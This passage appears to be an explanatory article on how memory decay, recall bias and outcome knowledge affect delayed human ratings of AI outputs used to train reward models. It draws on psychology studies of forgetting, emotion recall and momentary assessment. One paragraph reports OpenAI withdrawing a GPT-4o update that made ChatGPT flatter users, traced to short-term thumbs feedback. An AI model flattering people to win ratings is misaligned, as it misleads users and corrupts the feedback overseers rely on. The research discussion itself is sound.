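# How accurate are human ratings of AI outputs given long after the fact?

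## What a delayed rating is and when it depends on memory

Developers of AI systems ask people to judge things such as whether an answer helped, which of two answers is better, or how a conversation went. These judgements, given as scores or as choices between two outputs, are preference data, which developers use to train and test models. Most people give immediate ratings, during the interaction or directly after it. A delayed rating comes hours or more after the rater saw or used the output. If the rater does not see the output again, it is a rating from memory. Otherwise it is a rating with the output shown, however old the output is.

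Delay can change a rating in two ways. The rater may forget details (memory decay), and what they still remember may shift in a predictable direction (recall bias). The rater may also learn how the output turned out in use (outcome information), for instance that a recommended restaurant closed last year, which can make a late rating better informed than an early one. A drop from 5 to 3 over a week could have either cause, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Few studies test late ratings of AI outputs directly, so much of the relevant evidence comes from memory research, comparisons of immediate and recalled reports, and records of film and hotel ratings.

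### How ratings train a reward model

*Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, sorts human feedback mainly into scores, rankings and comments in ordinary language. Scores are simple to use, but people find it hard to reduce a complex judgement to one number, and scores do not separate outputs of similar quality well. According to *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, developers therefore mostly train on rankings. In a common set-up, an annotator converses with a model, reads two candidate replies and marks a preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually convert this to a choice of A or B. In a long conversation the annotator normally judges only the final reply, though in some set-ups the annotator chooses at every turn and the conversation continues with the preferred reply. Consumer products add thumbs-up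 and thumbs-down buttons, and occasionally show a user two answers side by side.

From these choices developers train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. It is usually a language model with a small extra component that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. The standard version, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

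P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is σ(2 − 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. With equal rewards, it would be 0.5.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made more probable, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) for each pair. If the annotator chose A in the example, this loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the two rewards a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap with a push almost three times as strong, because the model had given B a lower probability.

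The formula has no term for the age of a judgement, so a choice made ten seconds after reading counts the same as one made ten days later unless the developer weights them differently. Only the difference between rewards matters, which gives some protection, because a rater whose opinion of both answers has dropped equally will still pick the same one. Developers lose that protection if they build pairs from separate scores, matching a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. If people scored one answer immediately and the other a week later, a general drop in late scores could determine which answer counts as better.

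### Four situations

How much a late rating depends on memory varies with who gives it and what that person experienced during the original exchange. The rater may have to remember the output itself, the user's goal, the state of the task (what the user already knew, had tried or still needed), and how the exchange felt.

| Situation | What the rater must remember | What is still missing with the output on screen |
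|---|---|---|
| An annotator sees an old output for the first time | Nothing | The user's goal, task state and feeling, which the annotator never knew |
| A user rates an earlier conversation of their own | Output, goal, task state, feeling | Goal, task state, feeling |
| A person rates a long conversation or agent task only at its end | Earlier outputs, earlier task states, feelings along the way | Earlier task states and feelings |
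| An annotator rates the same item twice | Nothing about the item; only how strictly they judged before | The earlier strictness |

An annotator who reads a stranger's conversation a month after it ended is in much the same position as one who reads it an hour after, because neither has anything to forget. Both have to guess what the user thought, and they guess some things better than others. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had outsiders rate transcripts of people talking to recommendation systems. When averaged over several raters, the ratings were moderately reliable for accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction, and much less so for rapport and humanness. Ratings on many of the separate scales also reflected one overall impression of quality. *Substance over Style* (2025) compared users'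 own ratings of 155 conversations with AI coaches against the ratings of experts and of a language model, on 19 questions. Agreement was low to moderate, though the experts came closer to the users than the language model did. These errors come from the rater being an outsider rather than from delay, so they can also arise in ordinary annotation whenever one person writes the prompt and another judges the answers.

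Users who return to their own conversations once knew what they wanted and how they felt, but a transcript records only part of this. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to note their reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply while they chatted with an AI system. One user's opening message reads as a routine request for help preparing for a trip, but the private note shows that the user was anxious about it and had little experience of international travel. The assistant sent a standard checklist. The user found it generic and thought it overlooked that the trip was for a conference, but the next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. Leading language models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. Models predicted users' behaviour better when given these thoughts, a relative improvement of 41.7%.

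Human readers can also struggle to tell what a user wanted from a transcript. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) gave three annotators seven transcripts of emotionally coloured conversations and asked them to tick each user's goals on a list, such as getting advice or venting. The overlap between their answers and the users' own was between 0.07 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores probably understate how much a transcript reveals, because the annotators may have ticked too few goals, and the best language model reached 0.71 on the full set of 200 conversations from the conversation alone.

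None of this measures how much users remember when they reread their own words, which may be much more than a stranger could infer. By chance, one of the three annotators in the same pilot had been the user in one of the seven conversations. Lubrano and colleagues had collected the original ratings in the same session as the conversation "to preserve live emotional reactions". Weeks later, with the transcript in view, this annotator tried to reproduce their original answers. They matched their rating of how clear their emotions had been, but not their rating of how well the model had suited them. When they had to say which of two replies they had preferred, they were right 60% of the time, slightly below their 64% on other people's conversations. A single conversation cannot support a general claim, but it shows that users can fail to reproduce their original ratings even with the transcript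 in front of them.

A rating given immediately after a long task can still depend on memory. If someone works with a coding agent for three hours and then gives one score, that score is an immediate rating of the last few minutes but closer to a delayed rating of the first hour. Scrolling back shows the early outputs, but not what the person knew at that point or how annoying a mistake was before the agent corrected it. Lubrano and colleagues addressed this by letting users tag mood changes at any turn as they happened and review the tags afterwards.

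When an annotator rates the same item twice, they can see it both times, and memory is mostly a source of error. Annotators who remember their first rating may repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. The second rating is a better test of whether they would judge the item the same way again if they have forgotten the first and still interpret the instructions as they did before. If the item is one of their own conversations, they also face the difficulties of a user returning to an old exchange.

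### Three standards of accuracy

Studies assess the accuracy of late ratings in at least three ways. The first compares a late rating with the one the same person gave immediately. The second compares it with how well the output actually served the user. The third measures test-retest agreement, which is how often the same person gives the same judgement of the same item on two occasions. Test-retest agreement requires no outside standard of truth, so it cannot show that either judgement was right.

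A travel plan illustrates how far immediate and delayed ratings can differ. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary student, Alice, who asks ChatGPT for affordable summer destinations. A browser extension prompts her to rate the answer straight away and to reconsider once a booking confirmation reaches her email. We can extend the story to the end of the trip with invented numbers. When Alice first gets the plan, she gives it 5 out of 5 because it is clear and looks cheap. On the road she finds that two hotels cost twice what the plan said and that one connection leaves her six minutes to change trains. Back home, with the plan in front of her, she gives it 2.

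Her delayed rating of 2 is wrong by three points if her immediate rating is the standard, but it is the better measure of how well the plan served her. Her test-retest agreement is poor, although she paid attention and answered sincerely both times.

Alice could also give the same 2 for worse reasons. Suppose the plan worked but she caught a cold. A month later she remembers a miserable holiday and, without looking at the plan again, blames it for a hotel she picked herself. Her late rating then reflects neither her first impression nor the plan's real usefulness. Anyone who sees only the scores, 5 and then 2, cannot tell this case from the earlier one.

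Real users tend not to fit either case neatly. One participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues partly followed an AI-written itinerary. He found it useful for narrowing down attractions and hotels but less dependable on hotel prices. A single late score would have to combine both judgments.

The right standard depends on what the developer wants the reward model to predict. If it should predict whether a reply felt condescending, the user's reaction at the time is close to the true answer, and a later rating that differs from it has probably lost information. If it should predict whether a plan was good, the immediate rating is itself a forecast, made before the evidence was in. Usefulness is also the hardest of the three to check, because a late rating can't verify itself and a sound plan can still fail through bad luck. Records that don't depend on memory help. *Improving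 Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, tracks how often its agent's edits persist in the user's codebase.

### When developers collect ratings

Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe the usual practice as asking for ratings during the interaction or immediately after it. Developers who pay for annotation also have a technical reason to keep the interval short. They want judgements of outputs from the current family of models, because comparisons of other models' outputs train a reward model less well. Lambert describes a typical contract as running for about six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches, so the outputs are unlikely to be very old, and the annotator will often be seeing them for the first time. Little more is publicly documented. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts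 of the process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it.

It is even harder to tell how long after a response ordinary users rate it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT flatter people. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Neither account gives the usual interval between a response and its rating, or explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. OpenAI could ask the same users again later, or it could count return visits, which involves no rating.

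OpenAI keeps some of the records needed to measure how long after a response users rate it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people use the system, 300 users donated copies of their ChatGPT data. The available files included a list of the responses a user had rated, and the conversation files gave a creation time for each message. If OpenAI also logs the time of each rating, it could easily calculate the delays.

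Companies do not always use the ratings they request to train models. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sometimes asks users "How is Claude doing this session?", which calls for one judgement of the whole session. Under Anthropic's *Data usage* policy for the tool, the company cannot use answers to this survey to train its models. The policy covers thumbs ratings and written feedback reports separately, and does not give the usual delay for either.

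Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on signals from live use and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most interactions are short, so the model gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect this to change as agents take on longer jobs in the background and users check in only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but, in their view, clearer, because users would be judging a finished result. Each judgement would also cover hours of work that the user had mostly not watched.

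## What theories of memory predict about late ratings

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could change a rating over time, though not all in the same direction. The evidence for them comes from studies of memory for word lists, short stories, diaries and political events, so every prediction below about AI outputs extrapolates from other material. The predictions apply most directly to ratings made from memory, but they also apply to anything a rater must remember even when the output is on screen.

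### Forgetting curves

Around 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting. He learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and learned them again. He measured savings, the share of the original effort he no longer needed when relearning. Someone who needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later has saved 5 out of 25, or 20%.

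*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with Dros as the only subject. Ebbinghaus's savings were 0.58 after 20 minutes, 0.34 after a day and 0.21 after 31 days, so he lost about twice as much between 20 minutes and one day as in the following 30 days. Dros's savings were similar after a day (0.32) but only 0.04 after 31 days, perhaps because he had learned all the lists for that interval near the start of the experiment. Two people in an earlier German replication were closer to Ebbinghaus, with savings of 0.26 and 0.20 after 31 days.

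If ratings lost accuracy in the same way, delaying them from 20 minutes to the next day would reduce accuracy more than delaying them another month after that. Only this general shape, fast at first and then slow, can be applied to ratings with any confidence. Ebbinghaus chose nonsense syllables because they mean so little, whereas a conversation about one's own holiday means a good deal. The steepness also depends on the measure. When Dros counted how many syllables he could recite after rereading a row once, the number declined much less steeply than savings did.

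People forget some parts of a meaningful experience faster than others. In *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022) had 232 people listen to two short stories and retell them immediately and again a month later. Some people also retold them in between. In one story, a father and son ride a bicycle down a hill, the brakes fail and they hit a tree. The crash counted as gist, and the boy sitting on the handlebars as a peripheral detail. People remembered the gist better and forgot the details faster, whether or not they did the extra retelling. The extra retelling helped them remember both.

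A month after using a travel plan, a user may remember that it mostly worked but not that it got one train time wrong. Forgetting that error would raise the rating, but forgetting a clever suggestion would lower it, so forgetting doesn't always bias ratings in the same direction. Forgetting could harm comparisons more. If two answers have the same gist and differ only in one wrong figure, a rater who remembers only the gist has no reason to prefer either.

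### Judgements stored at the time and judgements assembled later

A rater may not need to remember the details of a conversation to rate it. *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment* (Hastie and Park, 1986) distinguished judgements people form on-line, during the experience, from judgements they base on memory afterwards. A user who decides halfway through a conversation that the assistant is hopeless can remember that judgement and report it a month later without remembering a single reply. If the user formed no judgement at the time, they have to form one from whatever comes to mind when surveyed, and may give too much weight to the most intense moment and the end (the peak-end rule).

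If raters form a verdict when they first see an output and store it, their late ratings should stay close to their immediate ones long after they have forgotten the details. Raters who instead assemble a verdict later from what they remember should give different ratings as their memory of the details changes, and showing them the output again could change their ratings a lot. Experimenters can prevent on-line judgements, which people make as they take in the material, by not warning them that they will have to judge. Paid annotators know that they will have to, so they probably store a verdict, but ordinary users who get an unexpected survey may not have one. Asking for an immediate rating also makes people form a verdict, which could make their later ratings more stable than those of users who weren't asked at the time.

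Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2011), in *Now I like it, now I don't*, tested whether memory matters even when people know they will have to make a judgement. They showed 72 people lists of six words, most with one unpleasant word at the start, middle or end. People rated the pleasantness of each list from 0 to 100, either immediately or after a ten-second typing task. The task made them less likely to recall an unpleasant word at the end of a list, and they rated those lists about half a standard deviation more pleasant. Ratings of lists with the unpleasant word elsewhere did not change reliably. The delay came after people had read every word, so it should not have affected a judgement they had already stored.

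The recall results fit this. When people could recall the unpleasant word, they rated the list 11.7 points below their own average for neutral lists, and 5.9 points below it when they could not. This second comparison is only a correlation, and recall may not have caused the lower ratings, because a word that upset someone more would also be easier to recall.

The evidence for the opposing view, that people's judgements are independent of what they remember, came mostly from studies in which the facts people recalled did not predict their judgements. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, questioned whether recall tests are a good measure of what people had in mind when they judged. In two experiments, he tried memory measures that participants generated themselves. In a direct comparison, one of these was linked to judgement, while a recall measure was not.

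People therefore probably combine a stored verdict with some of the details they can still remember. Ten seconds is a very short delay, though. After a month, people may be unable to recall most details, so the stored verdict could matter more than it did in the word-list experiment.

### From felt experience to general beliefs

Robinson and Clore (2002), in *Belief and Feeling*, proposed an accessibility model, in which people report emotions using whatever relevant information they can most easily reach. People can report a present feeling directly. To report yesterday's feelings, they have to remember particular episodes, and when those are hard to retrieve, they fall back on general beliefs, such as "I'm a calm person" or "meetings annoy me".

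The main evidence for the switch comes from how long people take to answer. *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009) describes how Robinson and Clore asked people about their emotions over periods of different lengths. Up to about "the last few weeks", longer periods took longer to judge, as if people were retrieving episodes and adding them up. Beyond that, answers became slightly faster. People took roughly as long to answer about the last few years as about the last few months, which is hard to explain if they were still searching for episodes.

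In three studies, with 69, 37 and 44 students, Robinson and Barrett also found that quick answers about long periods matched the students' general self-esteem more closely than slow answers did. In the third study, they asked about feelings "right now" as well, and the pattern did not appear in those answers.

Mill, Realo and Allik (2016), in *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions*, found a similar division in daily life. They prompted 110 Estonians seven times a day for two weeks to report their current emotions, and asked for a summary each evening and at the end of the two weeks. Tiredness and age raised the evening ratings of negative emotions and lowered those of happiness, relative to what people had reported during the day. Personality affected the two-week summaries. If ratings of AI outputs follow the same pattern, a tired user's evening rating of that day's outputs may be too low, while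 a rating given weeks later may depend more on the user's personality.

These studies varied how long a period the question covered, whereas a late rating usually concerns one short exchange that happened some time ago. A user might be able to recall a single memorable conversation for months. If the user can't recall the exchange, the model's reasoning still applies, and the belief they fall back on could be about the assistant, for example that it is usually good at code and bad at jokes.

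Experiments on visual memory give some support for this. Aldrovandi and Heussen (2011), in *Preference stability and memory*, describe studies in which people reproduced the size of an apple they had seen a few seconds earlier. Their answers moved towards the average size of apples, and of fruit in general. The less accurate their memory of the item, the more they seemed to rely on general knowledge.

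A rater who does the same will give late scores closer to their own average. Score differences between outputs will shrink, but differences between generous and strict raters will remain, so late scores would reflect the outputs less and the raters relatively more.

### Reconstruction from the present

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people recall an old attitude by starting from their current one and adjusting it for how much they believe such attitudes change. If so, a user who still likes an answer, and sees no reason why their opinion would have changed, will assume they liked it just as much at the time.

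The adjustment can go wrong because people's theories can be wrong. Crawford and Marsh (2023), in *Time heals all wounds?*, asked people how feelings about good and bad events change over time. Participants expected good feelings to fade more in the short term and bad feelings to fade more in the long term. The first expectation contradicts most of the evidence on fading. A user who assumes that delight at a good answer wears off within a week might remember having been more delighted than they were.

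Levine and Safer (2002), in *Sources of Bias in Memory for Emotions*, reviewed evidence that people update their memories of past emotions in light of later experience and current goals. In Levine's own research, people reported their reactions to O. J. Simpson's acquittal for murder, then recalled those reactions two months later. Those who by then thought Simpson guilty overestimated how angry they had been and underestimated how happy they had been.

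Averages can hide this kind of error. For *Sources of Bias in Memory for Emotional Reactions to Brexit* (2021), Schmidt, Muzzulini and colleagues surveyed 96 Remain supporters within two weeks of the 2016 referendum and again 18 months later. On a scale from 0 to 10, the supporters first rated their negative feelings on hearing the result at 6.03 on average, and later remembered them as 5.89, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet 47% remembered feeling less bad than they had first reported, 43% remembered feeling worse, and only 10% gave the same figure. Those who felt worse about the result at the second survey tended to remember a worse reaction, even after the researchers adjusted for respondents' original ratings.

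The study is correlational, so some people may have stayed upset because they remembered the day vividly, rather than the reverse. The first survey also relied on memory, since people answered it up to two weeks later. If the pattern holds for AI outputs, a user who has just had a frustrating session would remember last month's conversation as worse than it was, and a user pleased with a new version of the assistant would remember it as better. Averaged across many users, these errors might cancel out even if most individual ratings were wrong.

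*Immediacy bias in emotion perception* (2009) found that people perceive an immediate emotion as more intense than an earlier one, with gaps ranging from two seconds to 20 minutes. The effect did not occur with neutral material. A user may therefore judge an answer that annoyed them just now more harshly than an equally bad one that annoyed them last week.

### The faster fading of negative feeling

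Unpleasant memories tend to lose emotional force faster than pleasant ones, which psychologists call the fading affect bias. *The Fading Affect Bias* (Walker and Skowronski, 2009) reviews three diary studies in which people rated the pleasantness of events as they happened, on a scale from −3 to +3, then rated the same events again 3.5 months to 4.5 years later. Feelings faded more over longer gaps, and unpleasant ones faded more than pleasant ones. People remembered good and bad events about equally clearly, so forgetting the bad events cannot fully explain the difference.

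*Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias* (2026) summarizes research in which the bias appears within 12 hours, stays constant for about three months and then grows. It could therefore affect a rating given the next morning. Walker and Skowronski report that talking about events strengthens the bias, based on an experiment in which people described their memories to others up to three times. The bias is weak or absent in people with symptoms of depression.

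Hoehne and Zimprich (2025), in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, collected 12,314 memories more than a year old from 2,163 adults. In a single session, people rated how intense each event had felt at the time and how intense it felt now. Feelings had faded in 39.7% of the negative memories and 14.8% of the positive ones. A further 10% of the negative memories had become more positive than negative, while only 2.2% of the positive ones had become more negative than positive. The ratings of the original feelings are themselves recollections, but the diary studies avoid this problem and find the same bias.

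For AI outputs, this predicts that low ratings will rise over time while high ratings stay roughly the same. One reason for caution is that the memories in Hoehne and Zimprich's study were strongly emotional, with an average original intensity above 6 out of 7, and few people feel that strongly about an AI error such as a wrong spreadsheet formula. Another is that the studies measure how people feel about an event now, not how they felt at the time. Schmidt and colleagues cite several diary studies in which people asked to recall past negative emotions tended to overestimate them. Late ratings might therefore be too high if users are asked how they feel about a conversation now, and too low if they are asked how they felt during it.

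### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out find it hard to judge how uncertain it looked beforehand. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people judged that ending more likely than people who had not been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

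Alice, the imaginary student who gave a travel plan 5 out of 5 and later found its hotel prices wrong, would be prone to the same error. She may come to believe that the prices looked suspicious from the start and that she had given the plan a 4. If she now rates the plan as less useful, that new score may still be well informed, since the error is in her memory of how the plan first looked.

Hindsight bias moves a rating toward the outcome, up after a success and down after a failure. It does not require a long delay. A programmer who runs an assistant's code and sees it crash knows the outcome within seconds, and seeing the original answer again does not remove that knowledge.

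### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose a user whose scores average 3 gave one answer a 2 and another a 4. If the user stored an overall verdict on each, the late scores should still be close to 2 and 4. If the user has forgotten both answers and relies on general beliefs, both scores should move towards 3. If the user's negative feelings have faded, the 2 should rise and the 4 should hardly move.

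A rise in the low score is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism, because both general beliefs and fading predict it. The high score distinguishes them better, as does the score of a harsh rater who averages 1.5 and gave a disappointing answer a 2, since general beliefs would pull that score down and fading would push it up. Present feelings and hindsight complicate the test because each can move a score either way, depending on what the user now thinks of the assistant or has learned about the outcome.

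### An illustrative equation

One equation can hold most of these effects:

late rating = m + k(t)(T − m) + b(t) + noise

Here T is the immediate rating, m is the rater's general expectation of such outputs, and t is the time since the immediate rating. The term k(t) is the share of the difference between T and m that the rater retains, where 1 means all and 0 means none. The term b(t) is a systematic shift up or down, and noise is random variation.

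Take a user who expects most answers to deserve a 3 and gave this one 4.5. A month later the user retains 60% of the difference, with no systematic shift. Leaving noise aside, the late rating is

3 + 0.6 × (4.5 − 3) + 0 = 3.9

An answer the same user had originally rated 2 would now get 3 + 0.6 × (2 − 3) = 2.4. The better answer still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from 2.5 points to 1.5.

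Forgetting lowers k, but k can stay near 1 if the user remembers their verdict after forgetting the details. The user's general beliefs determine m, and present feelings can change it. For example, if a bad week with the assistant has lowered the user's expectation from 3 to 2, the answer they first rated 4.5 now gets 2 + 0.6 × (4.5 − 2) = 3.5. Hindsight bias and justified changes of mind after learning the outcome both contribute to b, so a large b is not necessarily an error.

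The faster fading of negative feeling fits the equation less well, because k and b depend only on time, not on whether the experience was good or bad. One way to include it is to use a smaller k for bad experiences. With m = 3, b = 0, and k = 0.6 for bad answers and 0.9 for good ones, a rating of 1 becomes 1.8 and a rating of 5 becomes 4.8, so their average rises from 3 to 3.3 even without any contribution from b.

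The equation is only an illustration, and its value of 0.6 is invented. Ebbinghaus's savings scores can't supply a real value because they measure the effort of relearning syllables. Estimating k from real ratings would be harder than it looks from the formula, because immediate ratings are noisy too. Some answers got a 4.5 because the user happened to be in a good mood, and these would tend to score lower if the user rated them again ten minutes later, before forgetting much. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would have to compare people who rerate answers after a month with people who rerate them almost immediately.

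## Reports made at the time compared with reports made later

Health researchers check ratings made from memory, such as a patient's rating of their pain since the last visit, against reports made at the time. In a method called momentary assessment, a phone or electronic diary prompts people several times a day to report how they feel right then. At the end of the day, week or month, the same people give one score for the whole period, and the researchers compare it with the average of the momentary reports. These studies cover pain, fatigue, moods and habits of thought, and related experiments cover sounds, films and mental effort. None of this research covers ratings of AI outputs.

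### Level and ordering

Ratings remembered later can have errors in level or in ordering. Suppose a user rates three replies 2, 3 and 4 immediately, and a month later remembers the ratings as 3, 4 and 5. The level is wrong, but because every score is one point too high, the replies are still in the right order and pairwise choices between them don't change. If the user had remembered 3, 2 and 4, the average would be right, but the first two replies would have swapped places, and a choice between them would favor the wrong one.

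Researchers often express an error in level as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They mostly measure ordering with correlations, where 1 means that recalled and momentary scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Ratings made at the time and ratings made later can correlate highly even when people have reversed their preferences. For example, Anna might rate two replies 2 and 3 out of 10, and Ben might rate the same replies 7 and 8. If a month later Anna gives them 3 and 2, and Ben gives them 8 and 7, both have changed their minds about which reply was better. The correlation across all four pairs of scores is still 0.92, because Ben's scores remain much higher than Anna's. Pairwise choices depend on how each person orders the replies, but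 many recall studies report only the correlation between people.

### Pain and fatigue over a day, a week and a month

In *The accuracy of pain and fatigue items across different reporting periods*, Broderick, Schwartz and colleagues (2008) tested how the length of the period rated, from one day to 28 days, affects accuracy. A related study, *Interference with activities due to pain and fatigue*, had 117 patients with chronic rheumatological illness rate how much their symptoms interfered with work, walking and relations with others, both daily and over periods of up to 28 days. Patients overstated the interference when they recalled periods of three days or more. But the correlation between recalled and daily ratings was at least 0.80, even for a month, so patients who had suffered more than others still reported more.

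The daily ratings in that study were also made from memory, at the end of the day, but this probably did little harm. In *Can end of day reports replace momentary assessment of pain*, a study of 105 patients, end-of-day ratings correlated with momentary reports at 0.90 to 0.92 for pain and 0.71 to 0.86 for fatigue. They also followed each patient's good and bad days. The average of seven end-of-day ratings represented the week better than a single rating of the whole week, with a correlation of at least 0.95 for pain.

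*Understanding recall of weekly pain from a momentary assessment perspective* (2004) compared weekly recall with momentary reports from 68 patients with chronic pain over two weeks. The correspondence between recalled and momentary pain was moderate to high across patients, but low across the two weeks for the same patient. Patients also judged directly whether their pain had changed, and their answers were only weakly related to the change in either the recalled or the momentary scores.

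Poor memory may not be the only reason. One week of chronic pain can be much like another, which leaves little difference to remember. Developers would face the same difficulty with two AI answers of similar quality. Late ratings could reliably distinguish an excellent answer from a useless one and still be close to chance at picking the better of two decent ones.

When people misremember the level of their symptoms, they mostly overestimate it. Peasgood, Caruana and Mukuria (2023) reviewed 24 studies with 4,701 participants in *Systematic Review of the Effect of a One-Day Versus Seven-Day Recall Duration*, and found that people tended to report worse symptoms and a lower quality of life when asked about a week than when asked about a day. The 71 people in *Memory for fatigue in chronic fatigue syndrome* also overestimated their weekly fatigue. In *Accuracy of retrospective pain measurement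 in patients with chronic pain*, 94 hospital patients remembered their average pain over seven days as worse than their diaries showed. Their pain while filling in the questionnaire was closer to the diary average than their recalled average was.

When asked for their average symptom severity, patients seem to think mainly of the bad episodes. *Symptom severity and exacerbation frequency in medically treated patients with acromegaly* compared three months of daily scores with the average severity patients later recalled. Depending on the symptom, only 8% to 22% of the daily scores were as high as the remembered "average". Patients also often left out mild symptoms.

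Patients whose headaches varied in intensity recalled their pain less accurately than patients with steady headaches in results given by Yoshiuchi, Yamamoto and Akabayashi (2008) in *Application of ecological momentary assessment in stress-related diseases*. Patients with steady headaches recalled an average intensity of 54.7, compared with 41.3 in their momentary reports, and the agreement between the two was 0.75. Patients with variable headaches recalled an average of 59.5, compared with 33.5 in their momentary reports, and the agreement was only 0.21. The agreement statistic penalizes errors in both level and ordering, and its margins of error were wide in both groups.

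Even if patients took the question to mean "how bad are your headaches when you have one?", that wouldn't explain the whole gap, because the recalled scores were still too high when the researchers counted only moments with a headache. The recalled scores were closer to those from entries that patients had made on their own initiative (60.3 and 66.8), presumably when the pain was bad enough to prompt an entry.

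An assistant that is very good on some days and very bad on others might therefore be rated less accurately later than one that is always mediocre. The link between variability and error may be specific to pain, though. *Real-time and recollected ratings of pain, mood, and fatigue in older adults* (Ho, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found it for pain but not for mood or fatigue, in a sample of only 26 people.

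### Emotions over a day and a month

People also often remember emotions as stronger than they were, even after a few hours. Mill and colleagues studied 110 Estonians, who rated their sadness at 1.34 on average during the day, on a scale from 1 to 4, and at 1.57 when they looked back in the evening. Their average anger rating rose from 1.11 to 1.29.

In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) collected 131,575 momentary reports from 1,889 people in Germany and Poland over four weeks. At the end, they asked everyone how happy they felt in general. They also randomly assigned 411 participants to rate how far they agreed that they had felt happy over the past four weeks, and another 374 to estimate their average response to the happiness prompts.

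Both groups remembered being happier than they had reported at the time (d = 0.33 and 0.35). They also remembered being more anxious and more stressed, with d between 0.46 and 1.20. Remembered and reported energy levels did not reliably differ. If the feelings had faded in memory, participants would have recalled less anxiety than they had reported. People appear to exaggerate both good and bad feelings when they recall them.

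Recalled emotions matched momentary reports more closely when people estimated their average response than when they rated the past four weeks. The correlation for happiness was 0.74 instead of 0.58, and the exaggeration of anxiety was d = 0.67 instead of 1.20. A developer who wants to recover users' immediate ratings might therefore do better to ask "what score would you have given this answer at the time?" than "how good was this answer?", although nobody in the study rated an AI output.

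Not every study finds that people exaggerate in later reports. *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention* (Colombo, Fernández-Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) describes two studies of depression with opposite results. In one, people with and without depression overestimated both their positive and negative feelings when recalling them. In the other, patients reported more severe symptoms in a daily phone app than in a conventional questionnaire about the past. Colombo and colleagues mention stigma as a possible reason for the second result, since patients may admit things to an app that they would not write on a form.

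### When recalled and momentary reports disagree about change

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, Webb, Hilt and colleagues (2025) looked at a comparable question about change in four trials of meditation apps, with 412 participants. The apps were meant to reduce rumination, the habit of dwelling on negative thoughts. Participants filled in a conventional questionnaire before and after their three- or four-week trial, and answered prompts about rumination several times a day in between.

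The two measures were moderately correlated at any one time (0.28 to 0.47), but their estimates of how much people had improved were barely correlated. That correlation was 0.03 in the samples that used one app and 0.20 in the sample that used the other, and neither was reliably above zero.

Noise explains some of this, because a change score combines the errors of two measurements. Webb and colleagues estimated the reliability of the change scores at 0.71 to 0.90 for the questionnaires and 0.50 to 0.77 for the prompts, where 1 means no random error. Even with the lowest reliabilities, two measures of the same underlying change could correlate at up to √(0.71 × 0.50), or about 0.6. A correlation of 0.03 is far below that, so the two methods were probably measuring different things. Forgetting is unlikely to be the whole reason, because some of the questionnaires were about what people generally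 do when they feel sad.

The questionnaires also showed larger benefits from the apps than the prompts did. The improvement from before to after was d = 0.77 on the questionnaires and 0.17 on the prompts, and the differences between groups were 0.37 and 0.14. Participants may have exaggerated their progress in hindsight, or the prompts may have missed a real change in how people saw themselves. Improvement on each measure predicted relief from depression even after the researchers controlled for the other, which supports the second possibility. The recalled reports therefore contained useful information that the momentary ones lacked, so a developer who found such a disagreement would be wrong to assume that the momentary reports were correct.

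### What people can still report after two hours

Momentary prompts miss anything that happens between them, so some researchers ask people to cover the whole interval since the last prompt, which relies a little on memory. Toledo, Stone and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Support for the coverage EMA*. Participants watched two hours of documentaries about ocean life, into which the researchers had inserted one burst of thunder. The thunder was loud or soft, lasted 15 or 45 seconds, and came 30, 60 or 90 minutes into the film. Participants answered questions as soon as the film ended.

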